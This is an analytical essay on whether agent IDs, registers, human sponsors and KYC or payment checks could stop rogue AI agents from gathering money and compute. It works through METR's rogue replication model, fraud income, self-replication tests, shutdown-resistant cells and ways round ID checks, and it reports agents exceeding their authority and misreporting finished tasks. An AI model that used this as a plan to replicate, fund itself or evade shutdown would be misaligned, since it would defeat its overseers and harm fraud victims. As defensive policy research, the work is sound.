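# Identity, registration and financial controls on AI agents as a limit on their money and compute

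## What an agent needs in order to keep running, and who can refuse it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with little human input. Most consist of a large language model, a program that generates text and commands, inside software that lets it operate a browser, run programs and call on other services. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. A person or firm normally opens the accounts, supplies the card and rents the computers, and the agent stops when that sponsor stops paying. Several proposals would formalize this arrangement by requiring every agent to carry an identifier, appear on a register, have a known human who answers for it, or pass a check before it could pay for anything. Whether such rules could keep an agent that has gone wrong from gathering money and computing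 power depends on what the agent needs and who supplies it.

"Gone wrong" here means misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Misalignment can happen without anyone intending it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares training a model to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn the rule its owner had in mind, or it may learn that the bedroom is allowed. A misaligned agent can still be under control if its operator watches it, restricts its access and can switch it off. A rogue agent is one that no human or organisation controls. Financial controls limit what an agent can obtain while it pursues its goals, but they don't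 change those goals.

The usual reason for expecting agents to seek money and compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, on which AI models run) is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate ones useful. *Rational agents have universal drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2013), gives the example of a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire more of both, by burglary if nothing in its goal counts against burglary. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and gave it its standard form, which is that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are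 likely to pursue them. His list includes resources, self-preservation and better technology. He also set limits that popular versions tend to omit. An agent may do better not to pursue more resources if it cannot easily acquire them or turn them into anything useful, or if it competes with others of similar power. Both conditions fit today's agents fairly well.

Another philosopher, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes the step from "useful to have" to "rational to pursue". A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to make it, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. A machine that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to hoard resources. Gallow then models an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds some bias towards choices that leave less to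 chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more options open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. This seems right as far as it goes, but the people who deploy agents do not pick goals at random, and some choose goals that are about making money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse agents whose developers tell them to survive for a long time or to keep earning revenue. The convergence thesis is hardly needed to explain why those agents would seek resources. Any agent with a long-term goal also faces the constraint that Arbel and colleagues start from, which is that an AI cannot run without compute.

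### From income to compute

To sustain itself, an agent has to earn money or take it, hold it, pay with it, obtain compute, and then run there and make copies. Qu and colleagues put the condition for the economic part as an inequality. Over a day or a week, expected revenue must at least cover operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of rented servers and storage, of transaction fees, and of failures and retries.

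When an agent tries to earn money, the client, employer or marketplace can refuse it. Agents have struggled to do paid work. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for a leading agent of 2025 on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, though later models may well do better. Narrower work can bring in a little money. One developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, quotes roughly a dollar an hour for running one of its models, or $168 for a full week. The two figures come from different systems and neither counts every cost, but together they leave almost no margin. Refusals therefore matter even when none of them is final, because every rejected order and closed account adds to the last term of the inequality. A control can work without stopping every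 attempt if it pushes the agent's costs above its income.

An agent that steals needs no clients, and its income does not depend on the market price of blog posts, but it still has to keep the money somewhere. A bank can refuse to open an account for it, and so can an exchange, a firm that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Because an agent is not a natural person, it has trouble opening either kind of account on its own. Advocates of registered companies run by agents rely on this, and expect any agent outside such a company to have no bank account. An agent can avoid banks and exchanges by keeping its money in a self-custody wallet, a blockchain account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for a self-sustaining agent because the blockchain's own rules give nobody a way to disable them.

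When an agent pays for something, the companies that move the money can also refuse the payment. A card network or the bank that issued the card can decline a purchase. If the agent holds a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, the company that issues the token can decline to redeem it, and the large issuers can also freeze it. If the agent pays in a cryptocurrency with no issuer, only the seller can refuse. Some sellers already accept such payments, including OpenRouter, which resells access to many AI models. New payment standards, including x402 and Google's AP2, are meant to let software pay without a person at the checkout.

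The compute link has two kinds of supplier. A cloud seller rents out machines. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs its own model on machines it controls and sells the output call by call. An agent built on a provider's model needs only a small, cheap server, but it depends on the provider at every step. An agent that has its own copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, doesn't need the provider, but it needs far more hardware. Qu and colleagues locate the choke point at the compute link. An agent with plenty of money may still depend on one host, or on one account that demands proof of identity, and whoever shuts that down disables the agent.

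Copying is the way out of that dependence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent's deploying a complete working replica of itself, with weights, application code and running environment, on other machines without human supervision. For Qu and colleagues a family of copies persists once it opens new instances faster than others take them down:

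λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If hosts close ten copies a week and the survivors open eleven, the family keeps running. Customer checks make each new account slower and more expensive to open, while identifiers and registers should make existing copies easier to find and close. Copies that call the same provider's model all fail if the provider recognises them and cuts them off. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer could also stop copies that share one wallet by withdrawing the funds, whereas copies with separate wallets don't have this common weakness.

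*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the stronger claim that once an AI replicates reliably, shutting down servers and monitoring calls to a model become ineffective. That goes too far if the copies still have to rent their machines, because shutdown remains a matter of speed and cost. Qu and colleagues similarly concede that centralised control affects "prevalence, not existence", though they mean this as a point against relying on it. But prevalence and size are most of what matters for an agent's ability to build up resources. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried in 2024 to estimate how large a population of rogue agents could grow.

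Nobody has yet shown an agent completing the whole chain unaided over a long period. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that partial examples mostly depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency. Uuk and colleagues, who graded 19 studies by the quality of their evidence, rate the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" and that for autonomous replication only "speculative", since the two studies they found on it point in opposite directions. These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not probabilities, and they cover systems released up to mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

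### Four families of control

Identifiers are the most basic of the proposed controls. An agent ID is a label attached to a running agent, with information that others can check, such as which model it uses and who operates it. It is meant to let a shop or bank know what it is dealing with, and to let an investigator trace what happened when something goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of tracing responsibility with an invented case from 2030. A householder lets an assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The investigation leads to an agent with a plausible name and build number, but nobody claims the agent.

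A registry is a public or private record of agents or of their legal entities. It lets others check an agent's identifier, which anyone could have made up, and it gives an authority an entry to cancel. A human sponsor is an identified person or firm legally answerable for what the agent does. The hope is that a sponsor who has to pay for the damage will take care to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues call the tie between an agent's acts and a human "thin" identity, and they think it is necessary but far from sufficient. The human may be dead, abroad, penniless or impossible to find. Even a careful one cannot review every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent, and everyone who runs agents has some reason to prefer that the agents' acts be hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues therefore also want "thick" identity, which would define the agent itself as a lasting unit that the law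 could reward and punish.

All of this information stops an agent only when someone who supplies money, payment services or chips refuses those who lack it. Much of the limit on agents therefore depends on the remaining family of controls, checks on payments and customers, which are modeled on banking. Know your customer (KYC) is the duty of a bank or other seller to establish who a customer is before serving them. An American bank must collect and verify the name, date of birth, address and identification number of anyone who opens an account. Money laundering is the passing of criminal proceeds through accounts and purchases until they look lawful. Rules against it also require banks and similar firms to keep records, watch for transactions that do not fit what they know of the customer, and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

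KYC deals with who the customer is, and the anti-money-laundering rules with where the money comes from and where it goes. Neither was designed to find out whether a person or a program ordered a payment. A payment from a properly opened account can look much the same whether the customer or the customer's agent sent it. Newer checks, called know your agent (KYA), try to fill this gap by establishing which agent is acting, for whom, and within what authority.

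### Four agents to test them on

How much these controls can do depends on the agent. The most ordinary case is a hosted agent, running on a company's servers for a known customer, that drifts from its instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which agents broke the limits on their authority even though the task was legitimate and solvable, across a range of models and types of work. Its diagnosis is that long-running agents need to retain the prohibitions as firmly as the goal. Such an agent has a real sponsor, a real account and, if the law requires one, a valid identifier, so it will pass an identity check. A limit on what it may spend or buy could still catch it. The sponsor or host can end it by revoking its credentials, but one of them has to notice the drift first.

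A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps on servers it controls. If a thief copies the weights out, or the model does so itself, the model provider can no longer cut the agent off, and no other party could have done so at every step. The copy needs enough specialised chips to run a large model, so a cloud seller's refusal matters far more than it does for an agent that pays for each call to a hosted model. The copy also has no genuine identifier or willing sponsor, so it must forge them or do without. The developer, however, knows which model is missing and has strong reasons to help find it.

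Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that these models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. They add that people can use and modify the models without the original developer's oversight, and that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the "unlearning" techniques meant to make them resist harmful changes. An agent on such a model may have nobody in charge because its owner lost interest or died, or because someone deliberately released it as an experiment, a motive Qu and colleagues take seriously. No provider can then withdraw the model, and there is no sponsor to sue. The agent can also copy itself more easily, because each new instance can download the weights from a public site instead of secretly transferring them between machines.

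The last agent grows rich without breaking any rule. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is an early and partial example; the BBC called it a "crypto millionaire" in 2025. Such an agent could trade, sell software, and hire people through RentaHuman, a site where agents pay humans for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues worry that it would not stay lawful, since an agent that adjusts its methods to whatever earns most may find that spam or fraud earns more. Until then its money is legally earned, and anti-money-laundering checks would have nothing to report. The researchers suggest attaching obligations to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize its funds, while keeping liability on the people who enable the agent or profit from it. But a court needs a ground for freezing funds, and it is hard to see what that would be while the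 agent keeps to the law.

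## METR's 2024 estimate of what unregistered agents could acquire

METR published its estimate in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. It covers rogue agents that pay for their own machines and try to avoid shutdown. Such agents would have no valid identifier or sponsor, so the estimate gives a rough idea of how much agents could acquire without registering anywhere.

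METR follows a population of agents through five steps. First, an agent gets loose, for instance when someone obtains a model's weights and runs a copy with nobody in charge. It then earns money, spends the money on chips, and starts more copies, which also earn money. Finally, the copies have to avoid shutdown long enough that the authorities cannot simply close them one by one.

METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email compromise would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In this fraud, a criminal poses by email as a colleague or supplier so that a firm pays the wrong account. METR thought rogue agents might obtain perhaps 1% of compute without running a legitimate business. Its team disagreed about how far the process would go, including whether a rogue population would ever pass 10,000 H100-equivalents, the compute of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which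 are widely used to run large models.

These are three people's judgments, and neither the 5% nor the 1% is a measurement.

### What 5% of a fraud market would buy

The income figure can be checked against reported losses. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of the harm that AI models can do with little computing power, puts losses from business email compromise at $2.9 billion in 2023. Five per cent of that is $145 million, somewhat short of "hundreds of millions". To take $200 million, the agents would need about 7% of the 2023 total, or 5% of a true total of about $4 billion. The true total could be that high, since some victims presumably never report what they lost.

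An H100 cost about $2.85 an hour at several suppliers at the start of 2024, according to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, after staying above $4.70 for most of 2023. At the lower price, one chip costs about $25,000 a year, so the $145 million would rent about 5,800 chips for a year if the agents spent it on nothing else. At $4.70, it would rent about 3,500. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at the lower price takes $250 million, or nearly 9% of all reported losses. METR's income assumption therefore reaches the 10,000-chip threshold only with a lower price or a larger share of the fraud.

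I would put less weight on the 5% than on the rest of this arithmetic. Fraudsters receive less than their victims lose, because the people who move the money take a cut and banks sometimes recover a payment. Writing the emails is also only part of the work. *Small models, big threats* simulates a fraud aimed at about 1,000 employees, but it assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts and has the model handle only the correspondence. A rogue agent would have to get that access and find somewhere to send the money. It would also compete with human criminals who can use the same models.

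Agents might be able to steal more than $145 million, which is a rough guide to what one market could support. This kind of fraud has become more common with generative AI, so the total may grow, and an agent that steals has no reason to limit itself to one method.

### Whether paying for compute is easy to stop

Some months before METR published, Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three authors, publicly defended part of the argument in response to an essay by Segerie (2024), *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Segerie argued that agents able to copy themselves, support themselves financially and adapt were a neglected danger, and that the world was approaching a point of no return. He wanted a non-proliferation treaty.

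In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Richard Ngo found the threat much less compelling. He argued that rogue agents would live at the fringes of society, fending off constant attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far less compute. Once they spent serious amounts of money, they would also have to fool law enforcement. He granted that a superintelligence could do all this, but for systems of roughly human ability he worried more about models that people deliberately deploy in sensitive jobs and that undermine institutions from inside.

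Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has had. Ngo answered that more labour makes them easier to detect. He added that if the agents got their money by crime and bought compute legitimately, the crimes would be hard to stop but "paying for compute" would be relatively easy to stop.

Greenblatt doubted the second half because locking down legitimate compute would require governments to control who buys or rents servers with eight H100s, which he thought could be very difficult. Wijk said that large numbers of untracked chips, both gaming cards and datacentre chips, are already spread around the world, and that he could buy or rent them from many sellers with minimal customer checks. He added that an agent could work through hired people, intermediaries or front companies, and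 that other countries might keep looser rules to attract business if the United States and its allies clamped down. Another participant in the thread said he had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, and that no seller had checked who he was.

Wijk also thought the agents could resist a determined shutdown without superhuman ability. If they worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, the police would face something like an insurgency or a hacker network, which states have found hard to eliminate completely.

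But he argued only that rogue agents of about human level might be difficult to shut down *fully*. He did not claim that they could take 5% or more of all chips, or enough to rival a well-funded legitimate company. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as producers handled newer and better chips with more care.

After that concession, Ngo and Wijk disagree less than they first seem to. Ngo is mostly talking about how large the population of rogue agents gets, and Wijk about whether it ever reaches zero. Wijk largely agrees with Ngo about size, which matters more for what agents can accumulate. What Ngo calls easy is something governments could do, but in 2024 a person with a credit card could still rent two dozen H100s unchecked. A check that applied only to very large orders would miss buyers of that size. Greenblatt had a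 further reason to care about even a small population. If governments wanted to slow AI development because it had become dangerous, capable rogue agents would not slow down too, and he guessed that this might make the effort 20% less likely to work.

In the same exchange, Greenblatt and Wijk estimated how much hardware a rogue copy of a large model would need. Greenblatt supposed that a future model's weights might take up five terabytes even after compression, which would fill eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each. Wijk assumed ten terabytes and twenty servers. Each server would do part of the calculation and pass its results to the next, sending about 32 kilobytes for every token (a word or fragment of a word). At that size, an ordinary datacentre link of one gigabyte per second could carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to be realistic and judged the link borderline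 but probably good enough. If he is right, the operator of a rogue model can rent plain servers without the specialised networking that large AI clusters use, which attracts less attention.

The same arithmetic makes his cells expensive, however, because each needs its own copy of the weights. A hundred cells with twenty servers each would occupy 16,000 H100s and cost about $400 million a year at the early-2024 price. The $145 million from fraud would pay for 36 cells. A cell that lost one server would also stop working until it found a replacement. Sharing one large installation would cost less, but it would be easier to shut down than separate cells. A smaller model would reduce this tradeoff, but the agents would be less capable.

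### How rent and income change the growth of a population

Segerie described growth with one comparison. Suppose a chip costs a dollar an hour. An agent that can earn more than a dollar an hour, continuously and by itself, can keep renting more chips, and something like an exponential process begins. He expected the number of agents to level off eventually. The comparison leaves out what it costs to open each new copy, and it leaves out the copies that hosts close. With both included, the weekly growth rate of a population that spends its whole surplus on new copies is

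g = (y − c) / k − d

where y is the weekly income of one copy, c its weekly running cost, k the cost of starting another copy, and d the share of copies that hosts close each week. The first term is the rate at which copies start new ones. The population grows when that exceeds d, which is the condition that Qu and colleagues state for a family of copies.

Suppose each copy of an agent runs on one server with eight H100s. At $2.85 per chip per hour, the server costs $3,830 a week. If the copy earns $4,800 a week, it has $970 left. Starting a new copy costs $4,830, made up of one week's rent in advance and $1,000 for accounts and setup. A hundred copies can then pay for about 20 new ones each week. If hosts close ten of the hundred, the population grows by 10% that week. The rent is a market price from early 2024, and the other numbers are illustrative.

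| Case | Weekly income per copy | Weekly rent per copy | New copies per 100 | Net change per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4,800 | $3,830 | 20 | +10 |
| Rent rises by 10% | $4,800 | $4,213 | 11 | +1 |
| Rent rises by 25% | $4,800 | $4,788 | 0 | −10 |
| Income falls by 10% | $4,320 | $3,830 | 10 | 0 |
| Opening a copy costs $5,000 more | $4,800 | $3,830 | 10 | 0 |
| Income is twice the rent | $7,660 | $3,830 | 79 | +69 |
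| The same, and rent rises by 25% | $7,660 | $4,788 | 50 | +40 |

In the starting case, ten copies become about 1,400 within a year and occupy more than 11,000 H100s. If the rent is 10% higher, the ten copies become fewer than twenty. A modest rise in rent could therefore have most of the effect of a ban when the agents earn little more than they spend.

In the formula, customer checks at a cloud seller raise k. They also raise c if the agent has to rent from a more expensive seller that does not check its customers. Checks by banks and card networks lower y, because some of the income never arrives or costs more to collect. Identifiers and registers raise d if hosts use them.

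If an agent's income is twice its rent, the rent has to rise by about 80% to stop its growth, compared with about 12% in the starting case. No plausible surcharge is that large, so somebody would have to refuse the agent altogether or shut down its copies much faster. Theft is the obvious way for an agent to earn that much more than its rent.

No population could keep growing at this pace indefinitely. The 1,400 copies in the starting case would need a combined income of about $350 million a year, more than twice what 5% of the email fraud would bring in. Before the population reached that size, copies would be taking business from each other, and y would fall. Finding 1,400 servers would also become harder, which would raise c. Growth would stop when the margin reached zero, even if regulators did nothing.

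### What agents have earned

The realistic row of the table depends on how much agents can earn, and their earnings so far have been modest. The agent with 2,000 blog posts and $200 a week would fall far short of a server's rent by itself. Because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once, twenty agents with that income could share a server and just cover its rent, with almost nothing left for growth. Together they would need buyers for 40,000 blog posts.

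A model running a real shop did worse. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let one of its Claude models control the stock and prices of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because the model sold goods below cost. Newer models did better in a later phase. The shop also had Anthropic's premises, friendly customers and human helpers for the physical work, none of which a rogue agent could count on.

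*ode to tunnel vision*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that cryptocurrency tokens linked to "decentralized" AI agents had a combined market value of $10 billion in December 2024, and that some of these agents had created other agents with minimal human oversight. Agents creating other agents is a small-scale example of the spreading step in METR's model. The $10 billion is a poor measure of what the agents could spend, because it is the number of tokens multiplied by their last price, and most of the tokens belong to traders. An agent that sold a large holding to pay for servers would also push the price down as it sold.

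A commenter on Segerie's essay argued that people will run profitable agents long before any rogue agent can support itself. They will rent more compute whenever it is profitable, and their competition will lower the price of AI services or raise the price of compute until the two meet. A rogue agent selling the same services would then earn about what it costs to run, so y equals c in the formula and no new copies appear. It would also do worse than its legal competitors, because it pays extra to sellers who don't check its identity. The argument seems right for ordinary work over the long run, but it doesn't cover theft or an agent that finds a niche before others do.

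### What models could do by 2026

The agents METR modelled in 2024 were mostly hypothetical at the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, tested the separate skills that replication needs, in simulated settings. Its 20 families of tasks fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping hold of the machines afterwards. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks.

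The tasks included creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment, opening an account with a cloud provider, and persuading simulated people to give the model money. Models were good at cryptocurrency transactions and at finding and renting suitable machines, and had some success at persuasion. Every model failed a task that required passing a simple identity check, of the kind banks use, with a made-up identity. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

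The institute expected this advantage for the controls to be temporary. Image generation had improved just after the tests, and the institute predicted that scores on the identity check would rise substantially with later models. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its self-replication evaluations at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. BABL AI's summary of those findings, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, lists passing identity checks among the tasks on which models had improved.

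The 60% is a success rate on simplified tasks, not the probability that a model could replicate in the real world, where it would need all the skills in sequence while someone tried to stop it. The AI Security Institute says that the gains appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and it considered real-world replication unlikely at the time. But the scores may understate what models can do. In the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others refused once they noticed that the setting was simulated, which does not show that they lacked the ability.

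The results support the compute step of METR's estimate more than the income step. Models could already find and rent machines in simulation in early 2025, and this has probably become easier. The results also weaken any control that depends on agents being unable to imitate a person on camera. Banks still have other controls, such as monitoring accounts after they open, but an agent that cannot pass a check can look for a person or company that can. Wijk's reply already assumed that rogue agents would use human helpers, much as money launderers use shell companies.

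The growth formula also assumes that a copy has to pay for its machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models copied themselves onto machines they had not rented. For such a copy, c is close to zero and there is no seller to refuse it, so checks on payments and customers do not affect it until it needs to buy something.

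## Identifiers for running agents

When a hosted agent drifts from its instructions, it may cause trouble on several websites before anyone connects the incidents. Each site's operator sees only an account or an internet address, and the company that runs the agent may hear nothing. An agent ID would give the sites and the company a common label for the agent. Alan Chan led three papers on the idea. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that governing agents requires knowing who uses them, where, how and for what, and proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) then designed the identifiers in detail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed IDs among other shared systems that agents would need, much as websites need HTTPS, the protocol that secures their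 traffic.

Chan's group worried from the start about sub-agents, which an agent can start to do parts of its task. Stopping the agent may then mean stopping its sub-agents too. In early 2024, there was no method for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### What gets an ID and what the ID carries

The ID belongs to an instance, meaning one running agent with its own user and history. The simplest example is a chat session, so one person with two chats open has two instances. A label for the model would be too broad, since one agent may be sending spam while thousands of others on the same model do nothing wrong. An account or access token works at only one service, so a telephone company can't use a hotel site's token to identify an agent.

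The identifier proposed by Chan and colleagues has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to each instance. The ID also contains attributes or links to them. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. An ID could also hold an auditor's certificate, or the user's identity from a customer check. The user's identity might be visible only to the authorities.

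The rules for copies matter most for an agent that tries to spread. A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it, so past incidents stay linked to it. If a session splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original. A fine-tuned (further trained) model gets a new system identifier that links to the old one. But a user can get around these rules by pasting an old conversation into a new session. To catch that, the company would have to look for similarities among its users' inputs, which Chan and colleagues consider invasive and perhaps justified only where the stakes are high.

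### Who issues the ID and who checks it

The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, issues the ID and sends it with the agent's requests. The shop, bank or server company that receives a request checks the ID. Auditors, regulators and the police might see it later.

Chan and colleagues consider three attacks on this arrangement. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the service, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The encryption that websites already use prevents the first attack, and a digital signature from the deployer prevents the second. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic tie between the ID and the particular agent's messages, so that a copied ID doesn't match another agent's messages. These protections show that an ID is genuine, but not that its contents are correct or that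 the deployer deserves trust. Chan and colleagues leave those questions aside, though they note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

Outside auditors may not solve this. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not certified.

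An agent's ID can also remain valid after its operator changes the model behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds up a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. The paper proposes recording a fingerprint of the model and of its usual behaviour, then checking for mismatches later. That might catch a replacement, but it would miss an agent that was already misaligned when its operator registered it, because the agent would match its own record.

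### An agent that rents a server

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a hosted agent to keep her prices below her competitors', and the agent decides it needs a server to watch them. It sends its ID to a company that rents out servers. The company checks the deployer's signature, confirms that the ID belongs to this agent, finds no record of serious incidents, and rents it a server for a month. The agent installs a program that checks prices so often that two competitors' websites go down.

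The competitors cannot see an agent ID, because the requests come from an ordinary program. They can trace the server's address to the seller, though, and the seller has a record of the ID used to rent it. The seller alerts the deployer, which investigates and revokes the ID. Several actions could follow, and each stops something different.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
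| Deployer revokes the ID | New accounts at sellers that check for revoked IDs | The agent, its existing accounts and the server |
| Deployer ends the session | The agent's use of the model in that session | The price-checking program, sub-agents at other deployers, and any money the agent holds |
| Seller closes the server | The price-checking program | Copies on other companies' servers |
| Deployer closes the user's account | New sessions for that user at that deployer | Sessions under another name or at another deployer |

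Revoking the ID does the least by itself, because it works only if other people hear of it and act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, points out that without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts a day, the agent can keep opening accounts for up to a day after the ID is revoked, at any seller that checks only the expiry date.

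Reid and colleagues count frequent renewal as a drawback for long-running agents. It is partly an advantage for limiting what an agent can accumulate, because the agent has to return to its issuer every day to renew its credential, and the issuer can refuse to renew it. This only helps if sellers keep checking the credential after the first sale. A seller that checked only when the agent opened its account would keep renting to it after the credential had expired.

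Besides helping with revocation, the links between parent and child agents could help police trace a crime to a user. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts many sub-agents, perhaps at different deployers, to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could perhaps do this by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

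However, investigators have to work quickly when agents are multiplying. In the starting case of the growth table above, a hundred copies open 20 new ones each week while hosts close ten. If the links led investigators from each closed copy to one more, hosts would close 20 and the population would stop growing. Where income is twice the rent, a hundred copies open 79 a week, so hosts would have to close about eight copies for each report. An agent trying to avoid shutdown also has good reason to start its copies where nobody records the links. Chan and colleagues reply that a service can refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID.

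### Whether sellers would demand IDs

Chan and colleagues expect several groups to demand IDs. Governments could require banks to obtain IDs from AI systems that make large transactions. Services would want to know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves, and large companies could avoid agents without IDs. Agents would then carry IDs because they could get little done without them. Chan and colleagues compare this to HTTPS, which spread without central enforcement. Browsers began warning users about sites that lacked it, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, automated the issuing of certificates.

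I think the comparison with websites holds less well for a misaligned agent. A website needs many visitors, so it suffers when a few big browsers warn people away, but an agent that wants a server needs only one seller willing to rent to it. In the example above, the seller earns a month's rent while the competitors bear the damage. Sellers of computing power therefore have less reason to ask for an ID than a company that loses money itself, such as Spotify. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues describe how one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

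Some companies would rather keep agents out. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Amazon changed its code to exclude competing agents, although its chief executive had said he was open to allowing them. Other technology companies fear that fewer human visitors will mean less advertising revenue. An agent facing a ban has a reason to pose as a human customer, because an ID would get it turned away.

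Sellers could also reward agents for identifying themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels", with simpler interfaces and higher usage limits than the ordinary website. The idea was attractive in 2025 because agents still had trouble with websites built for people, but Chan and colleagues warned that the attraction might not last. It has probably weakened already, since Reid and colleagues describe agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, that check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web.

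The first proposal was also more modest than its incentive argument suggests. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments in which services slow down instances without IDs but still let them in. Slower service might discourage spam, which depends on volume, but it would do little to stop an agent that needs to rent only one server. To stop that agent, sellers would have to refuse its order, and most would presumably do so only if a law required it.

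### Theft, targeting and privacy

The three papers acknowledge several risks. An attacker who steals an ID can commit crimes in someone else's name, and the innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues say that a stolen ID should be visibly marked as compromised and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Users could also lend out their IDs, or use an ID to buy goods for an agent that has none. A lender risks lasting damage to the ID's reputation, but Chan and colleagues admit that goods bought for another agent would be hard to track, as alcohol is when an adult buys it for a minor. Access to a rented server is even easier to pass on, because the buyer only has to share a password.

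An ID can also expose the person behind it. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked activity records to find agents with valuable access. Attackers who know which websites an agent visits regularly can plant instructions there that make it send them money. Advertisers and political campaigns could also follow an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, and try to influence the agent.

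The main answer to these problems is for IDs to reveal less. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But an ID that reveals less is less useful to a seller. If a server company knows only that the agent has an identified user, it cannot tell whether it closed that person's last account for fraud. It would have to ask the intermediary, whose response time would determine how quickly a banned customer could return.

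### Why a missing ID proves little

An order without an agent ID may come from a person, an ordinary program or an agent concealing that it is one. Ordinary programs often place orders without IDs, and Chan and colleagues think that extending the system to all software could be infeasible. Agents can also write ordinary programs, as the price-checking example shows.

Agents can also use a person's own login. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an Estonian e-resident (a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity) who has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He steps in only occasionally, to enter a security code.

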